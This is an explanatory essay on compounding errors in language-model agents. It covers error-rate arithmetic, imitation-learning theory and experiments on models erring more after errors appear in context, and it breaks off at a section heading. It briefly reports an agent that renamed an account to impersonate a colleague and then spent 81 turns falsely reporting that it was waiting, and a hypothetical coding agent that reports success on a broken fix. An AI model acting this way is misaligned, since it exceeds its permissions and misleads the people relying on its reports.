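# Whether training on self-generated error trajectories fixes compounding mistakes in assistants

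## What does it mean for mistakes to compound?

Mistakes compound in a system that acts step by step when a small chance of a mistake at each step becomes a large chance of failure over the whole task, or when one mistake makes the next more likely. This matters for assistants built on large language models because people now give them tasks that take dozens or hundreds of steps. One proposed remedy is to train the model on records of its own mistakes, so that it learns what to do after making one. Researchers use "compounding" for at least four different things, and whether this training can work depends on which of them is happening.

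### How an assistant writes and acts

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far, called its context. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. The model cannot remove a token from the context, so a wrong word becomes part of the input for everything that follows, and the model can only correct it in later text.

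An agent is a model inside a program, the harness, that lets it act as well as write. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a list of tools, such as a shell for running commands. The model outputs either an answer to the user or a tool call. For a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, so everything the model has written goes back in each time. Codex replaces the history with a shorter version only when it nears the limit of the context window (the most text the model can handle in one call).

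A turn is one model output together with the reply from the tool or the user. A turn can contain thousands of tokens. A trajectory is the complete record of an attempt, from the prompt through every output, tool call and reply.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix how a shop's website calculates discounts. The repository has two files with similar names, one in use and one left over from an earlier version. At turn 5 the agent edits the leftover file. At turn 6 it writes a test that imports the same file, and the test passes. By turn 20 it has built another feature on top of the edit, updated the documentation and reported success, but the website still calculates discounts incorrectly.

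*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,794 trajectories of command-line coding agents. In one, the agent's command to move into the project's repository failed silently at step 2. The agent took the empty output for success and built an entire website in the wrong directory. No error message appeared until step 23, when the version-control program git reported that the directory was not a repository.

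The mistake at turn 5 can affect turn 6 only through the context, which still contains the text of the wrong edit, or through the environment, where the wrong file now has different contents. The model's weights, the numbers that training sets, can't carry the mistake forward because they don't change while the model works.

### Policies, students and teachers

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) write the history after $t$ steps as $h_t = (x, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_t, o_t)$, where $x$ is the task, each $a$ is an action and each $o$ is what the environment returned. A policy $\pi$ gives each possible next action $a$ a probability $\pi(a \mid h_t)$. For a language-model agent, the policy is essentially the model.

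Training changes the policy, and the methods differ here mainly in where the histories come from. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect trajectories from a teacher, which may be a stronger model or a person, and train a student model to make the teacher's actions more probable by minimising $-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid h_{t-1})$ over those trajectories. The older name for this, from robotics, is behaviour cloning. In reinforcement learning (RL), the student attempts the task, each attempt is scored by a reward, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable. RL is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when the score comes from an automatic check such as a unit test.

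Trajectories are on-policy data if the student produced them and off-policy if another model or person did. In the discount example, a teacher who always picks the right file never shows what to do at turn 6 after a wrong edit at turn 5, so SFT on that teacher's trajectories gives the student no practice with that situation. On-policy data includes it as often as the student makes the wrong edit.

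### Four processes under one name

In the simplest process, the error rate is constant and the risk of failure accumulates over many turns. If the agent has a 1% chance of going wrong at turn 5, it has the same 1% chance at turn 6, whatever happened before. Editing the wrong file, for example, doesn't make later turns harder. Long tasks fail more often only because they have more turns where the agent can go wrong.

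An error rate can also rise because earlier errors remain in the context. Language models learn from their training text to continue a document the way it began, so a transcript full of mistakes may lead them to make more. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) calls this self-conditioning. In the example, the agent's statement that the leftover file holds the discount logic stays in the prompt, and at turn 12 the agent relies on it instead of checking.

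Mistakes can also cause damage outside the transcript. A fresh agent that took over the repository at turn 20, with an empty context, would find tests that check the wrong file and documentation that describes that file. It would have a harder job than the first agent had at turn 1. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a repository. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Rewinding the agent's memory would not have restored the account's name. Damage can also be gradual. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), 15 coding agents repeatedly extended their own programs, and structural erosion, a measure of how much complexity is concentrated in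 a few places, rose in 77% of trajectories. This measure describes the code and doesn't show how much of the agents' later failure the erosion caused.

A very long prompt may also hurt performance by itself, so the model might do worse at turn 60 even if turn 5 had gone perfectly. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) distinguish prompt length from the number of steps in a task, since a harness can keep the context short during a long task by summarising as it goes. They cite Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens. Every model had some runs that collapsed, and the collapses showed no clear correlation with the context window filling up.

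A constant error rate leaves accuracy per step flat while success on the whole task falls. The other three processes can all lower accuracy per step, so separating them requires an intervention, not just a plot of accuracy against turn number. Sinha and colleagues edited transcripts so that every earlier answer was correct, which they call a healed history. Any decline that remains comes from length, and any further decline when the errors are restored comes from self-conditioning. Similarly, giving the altered environment to a fresh agent without the transcript would isolate the effect of environmental damage.

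### The arithmetic of a constant error rate

Let $p$ be the probability that a single step goes right. Assume that $p$ is the same at every step, that the steps are independent, and that the agent never repairs a mistake, so that one error fails the task. The probability of getting through $t$ steps is then

$$P(\text{success}) = p^t.$$

An agent that is 99% accurate per step completes 100 steps with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Sinha and colleagues also solve for the longest task an agent can complete at a chosen success rate $s$. Setting $p^H = s$ and taking logarithms gives

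$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

For $s = 0.5$, $H$ is about 69 steps at $p = 0.99$ and about 693 at $p = 0.999$. An improvement of less than one percentage point on a short test therefore makes the feasible task about ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues see this as a reason for optimism about further scaling.

In *Objective-Driven AI*, a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) drew the opposite conclusion from the same algebra. If any one token has probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows. In his slides, he called autoregressive models, which feed each token back in as input, "doomed", and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He made the case again at a seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU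 seminar*.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that if the formula is taken literally, an error rate of 1% per token halves the chance of a correct answer about every 70 tokens, and a rate of 0.1% halves it about every 700, or roughly a page. Yet the main agent in the study by Shen and colleagues fixed 68% of the software bugs it attempted, in runs averaging 61 steps of many tokens each, so either $e$ is tiny or the formula leaves something out.

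The algebra is fine, but the argument assumes that errors are independent and that nothing corrects them. LeCun has conceded part of this. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) notes that he described independence as a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack it directly. Most tokens, they argue, are close to forced by grammar and by what the text has already established. Only a minority, the key tokens, depend on distant context or on knowledge of the world, and the serious errors fall there. They propose two error rates in place of one:

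$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k \,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k},$$

where $k$ is the number of key tokens and $e_{\text{non}}$ approaches zero as context accumulates. If a 1,000-token answer turned on 20 key tokens with a 1% error rate each, and the rest were safe, it would come out right about 82% of the time. LeCun's formula with $e$ at 1% gives less than one chance in 20,000.

How much this helps with long outputs depends on how $k$ grows. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text are key. If that share stays fixed, the decay is still exponential, only slower. The decay stops being exponential only if $k$ grows more slowly than $n$ or levels off, which they hypothesize it does. They acknowledge that nobody has measured $k$ and the two error rates together on one benchmark. This hypothesis is less plausible for agents than for essays,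 since a longer job usually requires more real decisions.

The claim that errors are uneven has better support than the claim about $k$. Shen and colleagues ran their agent eight times on each of 150 tasks. If every run had carried the same 32% risk of failure, about 7 tasks would have succeeded all eight times and almost certainly none would have failed all eight. Instead, 77 always succeeded and 28 always failed, so much of the risk came from particular tasks and little from bad luck spread evenly over steps. The researchers also restarted the agent from many points in 47 failed runs on tasks of medium difficulty and measured how often it could still succeed. In 17 of those runs, a single step accounted for at least half of the drop in the chance of success. In the other 30, the chance fell over several steps, which fits less well with the idea of a few fatal decisions.

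In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) argue that an agent's errors are positively correlated, because "a confused agent tends to stay confused". For a given average error rate, this clustering means that more runs have no errors and the rest have more errors each. Across ten models, mean success was 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes, 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, and 52.1% on longer ones. If the chance of failure per minute of human working time were constant, a 30-minute task would succeed about 20% of the time. Human working time is only a rough proxy for the number of agent steps, but the levelling-off is hard to reconcile with a constant failure rate.

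The assumption that agents never correct their mistakes fits the evidence less well. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error, though the models they tested date from 2025 and have since been replaced. Miranda suggests replacing the one-way formula with a two-state chain, in which an agent that goes off track has some probability of getting back on. If an agent goes off track with probability 1% per step and returns with probability 10% per step, its chance of being on track settles at $0.10/(0.10+0.01)$, about 91%, however long the task.

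A defender of LeCun can answer that $e$ was only meant to count errors the model can't recover from. That preserves the formula, but it means no one can read $e$ off a model's ordinary error rate. Chen and colleagues treat independent compounding as a useful null model, not an established law. They add that the departures from it are not all reassuring, since long runs often either go well or derail completely.

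### Which kinds call for training on the model's own errors

If the problem is a constant error rate, anything that raises $p$ will help, and a teacher's clean trajectories may raise it as well as any other data. The student needs practice with long histories if the problem is their length, but those histories can be free of mistakes.

In both self-conditioning and a damaged environment, a mistake creates a situation that a competent teacher's trajectories seldom contain. This gap between the states a model trained on and the states it meets when it acts is called covariate shift. According to imitation-learning theory, the total error it causes can, under some conditions, grow with the square of the task's length. Only these two processes give a special reason to train on the student's own errors. Repair also requires acting in states like these. To notice at turn 7 that the edit went into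 the wrong file, and to undo it, the agent has to act well in a repository it has already altered, with its own mistaken account of that repository still in the prompt.

Many failures may need more than a return to an earlier state. Wang and colleagues had the model Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and judge, for each, whether restoring the agent's own state to just before the first fault would have been enough. Claude judged that it would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, it judged that the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

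## When does theory say imitation errors compound?

The claim that imitation errors can grow with the square of the task's length comes from work on robots and video games. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves it for behaviour cloning and tests alternatives on a racing game and Mario Bros. People who train language-model agents still rely on it. For example, *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) cites the quadratic worst case to explain what is wrong with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a teacher's trajectories.

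### Where the square comes from

Suppose a task has $T$ steps, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wrong action. The teacher always picks the same action in the same state. The student picks a different action from the teacher with probability $\varepsilon$, averaged over the states that the teacher visits. A developer could estimate $\varepsilon$ by checking the student against teacher trajectories held back from training. The question is how much larger the student's total penalty is than the teacher's when the student acts alone.

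Until its first disagreement, the student has taken exactly the actions the teacher would have taken, so it is still in the teacher's states. The chance that the first disagreement comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$, the student's error rate on the states the teacher reaches at that step. Adding these up over all the steps, the chance that the student ever departs from the teacher is at most $T\varepsilon$. Once it has departed, it can lose at most 1 on each remaining step, so at most $T$ in all. Multiplying the two gives

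$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + T^2\varepsilon,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost.

One factor of $T$ counts the steps at which the student can make an error, and the other counts the later steps that error can affect. The second factor depends on the worst-case assumption that the student has learned nothing about the states it reaches after an error, and so may get every later step wrong.

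With a constant error rate, the cost under this assumption can be written out turn by turn. As Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, set it out, the first error comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ and ruins $T-t+1$ steps, so the expected loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \;\lesssim\; \min\{T,\; T^2\varepsilon\}.$$

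Imitation errors do compound in some problems. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes an example by Kääriäinen that is close to language modelling. A model learns to predict the next item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but then has to predict from its own previous output. By the formula the paper quotes, a 1% error rate in training becomes about 29 expected mistakes over 100 steps.

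The squared dependence on $T$ also depends on how one measures loss. If only the final result matters, as when a coding agent's patch either passes the tests or doesn't, a departure adds at most 1 to the loss however early it happens. The bound is then $T\varepsilon$, which grows with $T$ only because more steps give more chances to depart. An early departure is worse than a late one only if the wrong steps in between do harm of their own.

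### A two-state example

This example uses invented numbers to show how much depends on what happens after the first error. It extends Miranda's two-state chain by giving the agent a separate error rate for turns spent off track. The agent works for 100 turns, and any error while on track puts it off track.

| Error rate on track | Error rate off track | Chance per turn of returning | Expected errors in 100 turns |
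|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | makes no difference | 1 |
| 1% | 100% | 0 | 37 |
| 1% | 30% | 0 | 11.6 |
| 0.5% | 30% | 0 | 6.7 |
| 1% | 15% | 0 | 6.1 |
| 1% | 30% | 20% | 2.3 |

The second row is the worst case from the proof. The bound $T^2\varepsilon$ gives 100 errors here, which is uninformative because there are only 100 turns. For the third row, the chance of at least one error is $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63%, and on average 36.6 turns come after the first error. The expected total is therefore $0.63 + 0.3 \times 36.6$, or about 11.6 errors. In the last row, the agent spends only about 4.5 of its 100 turns off track.

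Training can therefore act on three quantities: how often the agent makes a first error, how often it errs after that, and how often it recovers. Recovery also slows the growth in total errors as tasks get longer. If the task is 200 turns long, the expected errors in the third row triple from 11.6 to about 35, while those in the last row only double, to 4.7. But a 20% chance of recovering on each turn is optimistic. With a 1% chance, the 11.6 errors would fall only to 9.2, and halving the rate of first errors would prevent more errors.

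### Is the quadratic cost unavoidable?

The bound applies to a policy that already has error rate $\varepsilon$, but cloning need not produce such a policy. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that in Ross and Bagnell's own example, a student that clones a single teacher trajectory matches the teacher exactly.

They therefore asked what any method could achieve with $N$ teacher trajectories. They prove that in an environment with $|S|$ states, every method has some task on which its expected shortfall is at least of order $|S|T^2/N$. Cloning a deterministic teacher never does worse than that order. The lower bound holds because the student has no data on what the teacher would do in a state that never came up in training, or where its own actions would lead, and in some environments a wrong guess can't be undone.

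The lower bound still holds if the student acts in the environment and asks the teacher what to do in each state it reaches. So training on its own mistakes has no guaranteed advantage in the worst case. DAgger, the best-known method of this kind, improves the dependence on length from quadratic to linear only where a wrong action does little harm once the teacher takes over. If an agent has deleted the only copy of a database, for example, the teacher's advice on the next command can't undo the damage.

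Training data can also fall between the student's text and the teacher's. *Projected Distillation* (2026) analyses training on corrected versions of a student's own answers. The error bound ranges from linear to quadratic in length, depending on how heavily the correction rewrites the answer. The analysis assumes a reward for every token, but the experiments score only the final answer.

Two features of these lower bounds limit how far they apply to language models. Rajaraman and colleagues' student learns each state separately, whereas a language model generalises. If it has learned to read one error message, it can usually read a similar one. Some of the most alarming results in robotics also depend on continuous actions, such as setting the angle of a joint. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with length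 even in seemingly benign systems, and contrasts this with discrete tokens, where the growth is at most polynomial.

### What log loss changes

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) allow the student to generalise and get a very different answer. They study cloning with log loss, the ordinary SFT objective. Summed over a trajectory, log loss is the negative log of the probability the student gives to the teacher's entire sequence of actions. Minimising it therefore fits whole trajectories, not just single steps.

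Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies the student could end up with, and $n$ the number of teacher trajectories. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the student's expected total reward falls short of the teacher's by at most

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The length $T$ doesn't appear. For that to mean that length has no effect, several conditions must hold:

- The trajectories are independent, and training finds the policy in $\Pi$ with the lowest log loss.
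- $\Pi$ contains the teacher's exact policy. The literature calls this realizability.
- The total reward for a trajectory lies between 0 and $R$, and $R$ doesn't grow with $T$. A pass/fail task has $R=1$. If every step earns its own reward, $R$ equals $T$ and the bound is linear in length.
- The complexity of the policy class, $\log|\Pi|$, doesn't grow with $T$ either. This is plausible when the student uses the same parameters at every step. With separate parameters for each step, the bound gains another factor of $T$.
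- The teacher is deterministic. If it acts at random, the shortfall shrinks more slowly, with $1/\sqrt{n}$. It still doesn't depend on $T$ when $R$ is fixed, but with a reward at every step the number of trajectories needed can grow as $T^2$.

The older analysis bounded the error per step and multiplied it by $T$ to get the chance that the student departs from the teacher at some point. Foster and colleagues bound that chance directly. It is the same in the teacher's runs as in the student's, because the two are identical until the first disagreement. Counting $n$ in trajectories also helps, because a 100-turn demonstration contains ten times as many examples of what to do as a 10-turn one.

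In the two-state example, this result concerns only first errors. A student that departs from the teacher may still lose the whole reward $R$, but with enough demonstrations it will rarely depart, and the number needed doesn't depend on the length of the task. The result doesn't help a developer who has already measured an error rate of 1% per turn on the teacher's states, because the old bound still applies to that agent.

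Foster and colleagues also show that, under these conditions, no method that consults the teacher during training can improve on log-loss cloning across all policy classes. Such a method can still do better in particular cases. In one example, which they call "somewhat contrived", the teacher's first action is very hard to copy, but the second step, which can correct a wrong first action, is easy to learn. A student that practises on its own mistakes learns the task in a few episodes, while one that only has the teacher's trajectories needs far more data. Real tasks may well be like this, since undoing an edit is often easier than knowing in advance which edit to make.

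Foster and colleagues' experiments mostly agree with the theorem. The student had the same architecture as the teacher and started from random weights. On a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, its shortfall didn't grow noticeably with the length of the task. It did grow on the language task, which was to close a string of open brackets in the right order. They attribute this to longer strings requiring a more complex teacher policy, which violates the condition on $\log|\Pi|$. The norms of the teacher's weights, which they used as a rough measure of complexity, rose with length.

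Language models meet some of the conditions easily. SFT uses log loss, a transformer applies the same weights at every position, and many agent tasks are pass/fail. Realizability is harder to defend when a small model copies a much larger one or a person who knows things not in the prompt.

### Students that cannot represent their teacher

When $\Pi$ doesn't contain the teacher, theorists call the student misspecified. The best one can ask is that training finds a policy nearly as good as the best in $\Pi$. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, measure this with the squared Hellinger distance $D^2$, which is 0 when two policies produce the same distribution of trajectories and 2 when they have no trajectory in common. They look for the smallest factor $C$ such that

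$$D^2(\text{student}, \text{teacher}) \le C \cdot \min_{\pi \in \Pi} D^2(\pi, \text{teacher}) + (\text{a term that vanishes with more data}).$$

For log loss, $C$ can be of order $T$, and more data doesn't help. If the best available policy is at distance 0.001 from the teacher, training on a 100-step task may choose one at a distance of order 0.1. On a 1,000-step task, it may choose one that barely resembles the teacher.

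Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that no objective that sums per-step losses can avoid this factor, including the objectives of some methods that train on the student's own states. I would put less weight on this result because the proof uses models with separate parameters for each step, and the best policy in it is at distance $2^{-T}$, which is so small that multiplying it by $T$ hardly matters. They acknowledge the small distance as a caveat.

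Error can grow this way without one mistake causing another. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which no token depends on any earlier one. The correct output is $T$ fair coin flips for a common prompt and all ones for a rare prompt, which occurs with probability $1/T$. The model's single parameter $\theta$, between 0 and 1, tilts every token towards one, weakly for common prompts and strongly for rare prompts. With $\theta=0$, the model is wrong only on rare prompts, so $D^2$ is at most $2/T$.

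Minimizing log loss gives $\theta=1$ instead, even with unlimited data. A rare prompt adds to the loss at each of its $T$ tokens, which makes up for its rarity. With $T=100$, each coin flip for a common prompt now has a 52.5% chance of being a one. This shifts the number of ones in the whole output by about half a standard deviation, and the shift stays that large however long the output is. Rare prompts barely benefit, since the chance of writing 100 ones for them is still below one in a trillion. Training on the model's own outputs has no covariate shift to remove here, because earlier tokens don't influence later ones.

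The factor $T$ can be reduced too. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a method which compares policies on whole trajectories brings $C$ down to a constant using only the teacher's data, but it is computationally impractical. Jiang and colleagues give an efficient method with a factor of order $\sqrt{T}$ for a simple class of models with two possible tokens. They also prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no efficient method that returns a single model from the class can do better in general.

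Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, object that the growth comes from the choice of distance. If we measure error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which log loss minimises, $C$ is a constant, and length enters only through a term that more data can shrink. This is correct, but even the best available policy can have a large KL divergence. In the coin-flip example, the best KL divergence stays above a fixed constant while the best $D^2$ falls towards zero, so a guarantee of coming close to the best KL is weak. The Hellinger distance is more informative for a user who cares how often the task succeeds.

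In *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), students learned from experts in partially observable environments, on tasks of 50 to 450 steps. Cloning got markedly worse as tasks got longer, and DAgger declined less. Foster and colleagues had found that length made little difference when the student could represent the expert. This suggests that misspecification, where the student cannot represent the expert, is a more basic cause than length.

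Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, tested this on language models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They made each teacher by applying reinforcement learning to the student's own base model, so the student could represent it. On arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems, SFT matched the teacher, and on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own output, was neither more accurate nor faster than SFT. But SFT fell well short of the teacher on grade-school mathematics when the teacher was the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

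Zhang and colleagues also prove that SFT can fail in this way on a single-step task, where nothing can compound, because the teacher may rarely give the answers that the student can learn. But their experiment doesn't fully isolate representability, because a teacher trained from the student's base model probably also writes much as the student already does, which could make it easier to copy. The tasks also each required one written answer, with no tools and no environment to damage.

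### Teachers that make mistakes

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* that on-policy distillation often beats SFT even when student and teacher share an architecture, so misspecification can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that the teacher is noisy. At each step it follows a good policy with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise draws its action from some noise distribution. The student's goal is to match the good policy rather than the teacher's noisy version of it.

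If the student only has the teacher's trajectories, the number of trajectories it needs can grow like $(1-\eta)^{-T}$. This is the $p^t$ formula applied to the teacher. With 5% noise, only about one 100-step trajectory in 170 is free of it. If the student instead acts for itself and queries the noisy teacher at each state it reaches, the number of rounds grows no faster than $T^2$. On-policy data helps here because the student's own actions determine which states come next, which keeps the teacher's mistakes out of the history.

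This needn't contradict Zhang and colleagues, whose students only had to match the teacher as it was. In Sriraman and colleagues' experiments, SFT was also competitive when the teacher was clean. On-policy methods did better when the teacher's answers were corrupted 20% of the time on an addition task, or sampled at a temperature of 4 on mathematics problems, which makes output far more random than the usual setting of 1. The student in the theory also gets no reward signal, whereas developers of coding agents can run the tests and discard the teacher's failed trajectories. This removes some of the noise before training, but a trajectory that passes may still contain mistakes the teacher later repaired.

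## Do models err more after seeing errors in their context?

In most experiments, models err more after seeing errors in their context. The loss of accuracy ranges from nothing to more than 40 percentage points, depending on the model and on what it has to do after the error. Studies disagree mainly about thinking models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Sinha and colleagues found one family of these models unaffected by earlier errors, but a later study found large losses in the same family.

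*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Muru Zhang and colleagues, 2023) described an early form of the problem. Chatbots gave a wrong answer and then supported it with false claims, some of which they could recognise as false when asked about them separately. But a model will make several errors on a hard question even if the earlier ones don't cause the later ones, so experiments that edit the errors in the context give stronger evidence.

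### Separating errors from length

Sinha and colleagues edited transcripts of a task in which almost any model can do a single step. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. On each turn the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and reports the result. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, the total after those two words is 57. The user supplies the words, so the model doesn't have to plan anything.

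Each turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to the total it had last reported, even if that total was already wrong, so an early slip didn't automatically make later turns wrong. Accuracy per turn still fell as the task went on. The models were open-weight Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and they answered without reasoning first. All but the smallest got the first turn right nearly every time, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. The same models stayed almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers, so the difficulty was keeping track of the total.

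To separate the effect of earlier errors (self-conditioning) from the effect of context length, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at turn 1, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Length reduced accuracy less in larger models, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters were close to perfect at turn 100 after a correct history. But those three still got worse as the share of wrong answers increased.

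*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) separated the same two factors within a single long answer. Models had to write the complement of a DNA sequence, replacing A with T, C with G and vice versa. Each letter of the answer depends only on the matching letter of the input, so an earlier mistake doesn't change what the next letter should be. Precision was surprisingly low, averaging 37.8% across more than 50 models.

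Amit and colleagues took a model's own answer up to some point, corrected some of its wrong letters or corrupted some of its right ones, and had the model write the next letter again. On average, raising the share of correct earlier letters by 10 percentage points raised the chance of a correct next letter by about 4 points. Errors far back in the answer mattered as well as recent ones. After adjusting each for the other, accuracy across the whole preceding answer had about twice the effect of accuracy in the last ten letters.

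Here too, accuracy fell as the answer grew longer. With the share of earlier errors held fixed, the chance of a correct letter dropped by about 43 percentage points, nearly all of it within the first 67 letters. By the paper's own figures, that drop is about as large as the average difference between an entirely correct and an entirely wrong history, although Amit and colleagues treat earlier errors as the main factor and length as a background one. They didn't vary length experimentally, so the 43-point drop is only an association.

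The DNA task may exaggerate the effect of errors. A model copying a long sequence has to find its place in the input, and it may do so by matching the letters it has just written. Random wrong letters could then make it lose its place, which is less likely to happen when an agent is writing code. However, distant errors also have a strong influence, which is some evidence against this explanation.

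### Trying the same problem again

In both of these tasks, the model moves on to something new after each error. Assistants also often have to retry a task they have just failed, and the effect is easier to produce in that situation. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 reasoning models on eight benchmarks covering competition mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and a number puzzle. Each model received a problem, one or two wrong solutions, and instructions to check each solution step by step, declare it correct or incorrect, and then write its own. The baseline was the same model's accuracy when it saw only the problem.

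These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions for school students, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Benchmark | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | AIME 2024 | 51.9 | 17.5 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | 65.0 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2024 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 95.0 |
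| GPT-5 | AIME 2024 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 |
| GPT-5 | AIME 2025 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT 2024 | 39.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | GPQA | 57.6 | 34.2 | 23.3 |

The competition figures come from very few problems. Cheng and colleagues kept only problems that strong open models sometimes solved and sometimes failed, which left 10 of the 30 on AIME 2024. Each model answered each problem 16 times. With one wrong draft in its context, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, fell from 83 correct answers out of 160 to 28, while GPT-5 went from 142 to 141. Chance can't plausibly explain the drop for GPT-OSS-20B, but its size might be very different on another ten problems.

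The effect on open models also holds on larger benchmarks. On 653 number puzzles, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 78.3% to 41.6% with one wrong draft, and Qwen3-32B from 78.5% to 43.4%. There is less evidence that the strongest models are nearly immune, because Cheng and colleagues ran GPT-5 and the Gemini models only on the competition problems to save money. The selection also excludes easy problems, where wrong drafts would be rare in practice.

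The number puzzle is the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers into an expression equal to 24. Cheng and colleagues used it to measure whether a new answer resembled the wrong draft. An expression can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and an operation at each branching point. The tree edit distance between two expressions is the smallest number of points that must be added, removed or relabeled to turn one tree into the other.

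Suppose the numbers are 6, 4, 2 and 2, the target is 24, and the draft is $6 \times 4 + 2 \times 2$, which makes 28. Changing one operation gives a correct answer, $6 \times 4 + (2 - 2)$. Another correct answer, $(6 \times 2) \times (4 - 2)$, is four changes away. A model that starts from scratch might find either, but one that relies on the draft will tend towards the closer one.

On average, answers written after seeing a wrong draft were closer to that draft than answers the same models wrote without seeing it. This also held when Cheng and colleagues removed a line from the prompt that had allowed models to reuse sound ideas from the draft. An answer can be close to a wrong draft and still be correct, as the example shows, but the measure shows that the draft affects how a model approaches the problem as well as lowering its accuracy.

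A wrong answer in the context can also make later answers less accurate when it comes with no worked solution. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, built conversations in which the user asks a question, the assistant gives a wrong answer, and the user asks again without objecting. They repeated this exchange up to ten times before recording the model's own answer. For multiple-choice questions, they picked the wrong answer at random. Across six benchmarks, the accuracy of three small open models fell by 10–42% after one wrong answer and by 24–62% after five.

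They also counted how many of the models' wrong answers were the planted one. GPQA has four options per question, so a model choosing at random among the three wrong ones would match the planted answer about a third of the time. For seven open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, the planted answer made up 45–87% of wrong answers after two repetitions, 65–94% after five and 75–99% after ten. How often a model solved a problem on its own was only weakly related to how often it solved the same problem after the planted errors.

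Frontier models also made more errors in this design. Nam and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 43 problems about shapes, and accuracy fell by an average of 37% after wrong answers attributed to the assistant. On programming problems that each model had failed at its first attempt, accuracy fell by 36% after five wrong solutions.

Several things could explain why these losses are far larger than GPT-5's. The prompt didn't tell the models to check the earlier answers, and it repeated the same mistake several times. It is also unusual for a user to ask the same question repeatedly without complaint, and a model might reasonably treat the answer as accepted. Newer models have replaced all those tested, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

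### Telling the model that the answer is wrong

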